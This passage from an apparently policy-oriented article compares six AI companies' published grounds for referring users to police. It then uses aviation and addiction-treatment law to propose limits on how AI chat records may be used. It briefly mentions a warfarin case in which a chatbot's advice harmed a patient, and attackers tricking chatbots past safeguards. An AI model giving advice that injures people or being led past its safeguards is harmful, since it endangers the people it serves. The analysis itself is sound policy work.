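Cheon and colleagues then read 27 public documents from six companies to see what users could know about such decisions in advance.

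| Company | What may lead to a referral or disclosure | Do the documents state that a person decides? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, in its safety notice; broader grounds in its privacy policy | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No |
| Meta | Emergencies; protection of rights and property; fraud prevention | No |
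| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | No |
| Google and xAI | Protection of rights, property or safety, with no recipient named | No |

OpenAI looks the strictest only if its safety notice takes precedence over its privacy policy, and no company states which of its documents takes precedence. No company requires an identifiable target for a referral, discloses which facts decide one, promises to tell users afterwards, or restricts how the police may use a conversation.

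The three evaluators, all co-authors, agreed on 41 of 48 judgments. They assessed companies' published documents, which can differ from what the companies do. In the Florida case, for example, Anthropic's staff reviewed the messages even though its documents don't promise human review before a referral.

Companies can reasonably argue for flexible criteria, since no list can cover every threat and a narrow rule could miss a real attack. In response, Cheon and colleagues propose a limited exception that would let a company refer a user to the police if the user is clearly preparing an attack, for instance by obtaining a weapon, even if no date or target is known. The company would have to publish this exception in advance. They also recommend sending risks of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services instead of the police, which would most help the users who have the strongest reason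 to hide what they are thinking.

### Can the law confine safety records to safety?

A promise to use a record only for safety is weak protection by itself. The company can change its policy or go bankrupt, and a court can compel disclosure, as happened in the publishers' case against OpenAI. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle binds the controller but does not stop a prosecutor with a valid order. Privacy advocates can therefore fairly argue that deleting a chat is the only sure way to prevent its misuse. The best answer is a law that restricts later use of the records, and aviation has had such laws for decades.

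Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder so that investigators can hear what the crew said before an accident. EU Regulation 996/2010 bars the authorities from releasing the recording or using it for anything except a safety investigation, unless a court or other competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to this and future investigations. The regulation also requires everyone involved to keep the recording from being erased after the event. The investigators work independently of anyone who assigns blame.

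Confidential reporting protects people who describe their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent reports to NASA since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. Sending the reports to NASA keeps them away from the aviation regulator, which can suspend a pilot's licence. The regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

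Even with this protection, people in aviation have disagreed about how long cockpit recordings should be kept. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet shortly after take-off. Investigators had no cockpit recording of the accident because the recorder overwrote itself every two hours and nobody switched it off in time. The EU already required 25-hour recorders on new large airliners, and the US Congress ordered the same that year. The main American pilots' union had opposed longer recordings, partly because it feared misuse.

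The cockpit voice recorder deletes nearly all of what it records, which works because people usually notice an aviation accident at once. The same design would have failed in the warfarin case, because several days passed before the mother reached hospital and more could have passed before anyone suspected the chatbot. Pilots also do a closely regulated job and know that they are being recorded. The mother never used the chatbot and had no such warning.

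The biggest difference is who needs protection. Aviation law mainly protects crew members, so that they will speak openly about their mistakes. In the warfarin case, the mistake came from the companies' product, and the family needs the chat to prove it. If lawmakers copied the cockpit rule, they could keep the best evidence from the injured patient and shield the pharmacy and the AI company from a lawsuit.

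American law on addiction treatment offers a better model for protecting users. Cheon and colleagues explain that nobody may use a patient's treatment records against that patient in criminal or other proceedings without consent or a court order. They propose a similar check before a court punishes a user for a conversation that a company has referred to the police. A law on AI incident records could go further and bar anyone from using the records against the people who appear in them, while letting those people use the records against the company. To encourage reporting, it could also reduce regulators' fines for companies that promptly disclose a failure, without limiting victims' claims.

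Deliberate misuse would remain a hard case for a law protecting AI records. If an attacker tricks a chatbot into helping with a crime, the chat is both evidence against the attacker and the best record of how the safeguard failed. Aviation's confidential reporting does not protect criminals, and few legislators would want a law on AI records to do so. But once police can use records of misuse, people whom the software has flagged by mistake also have reason to fear those records.
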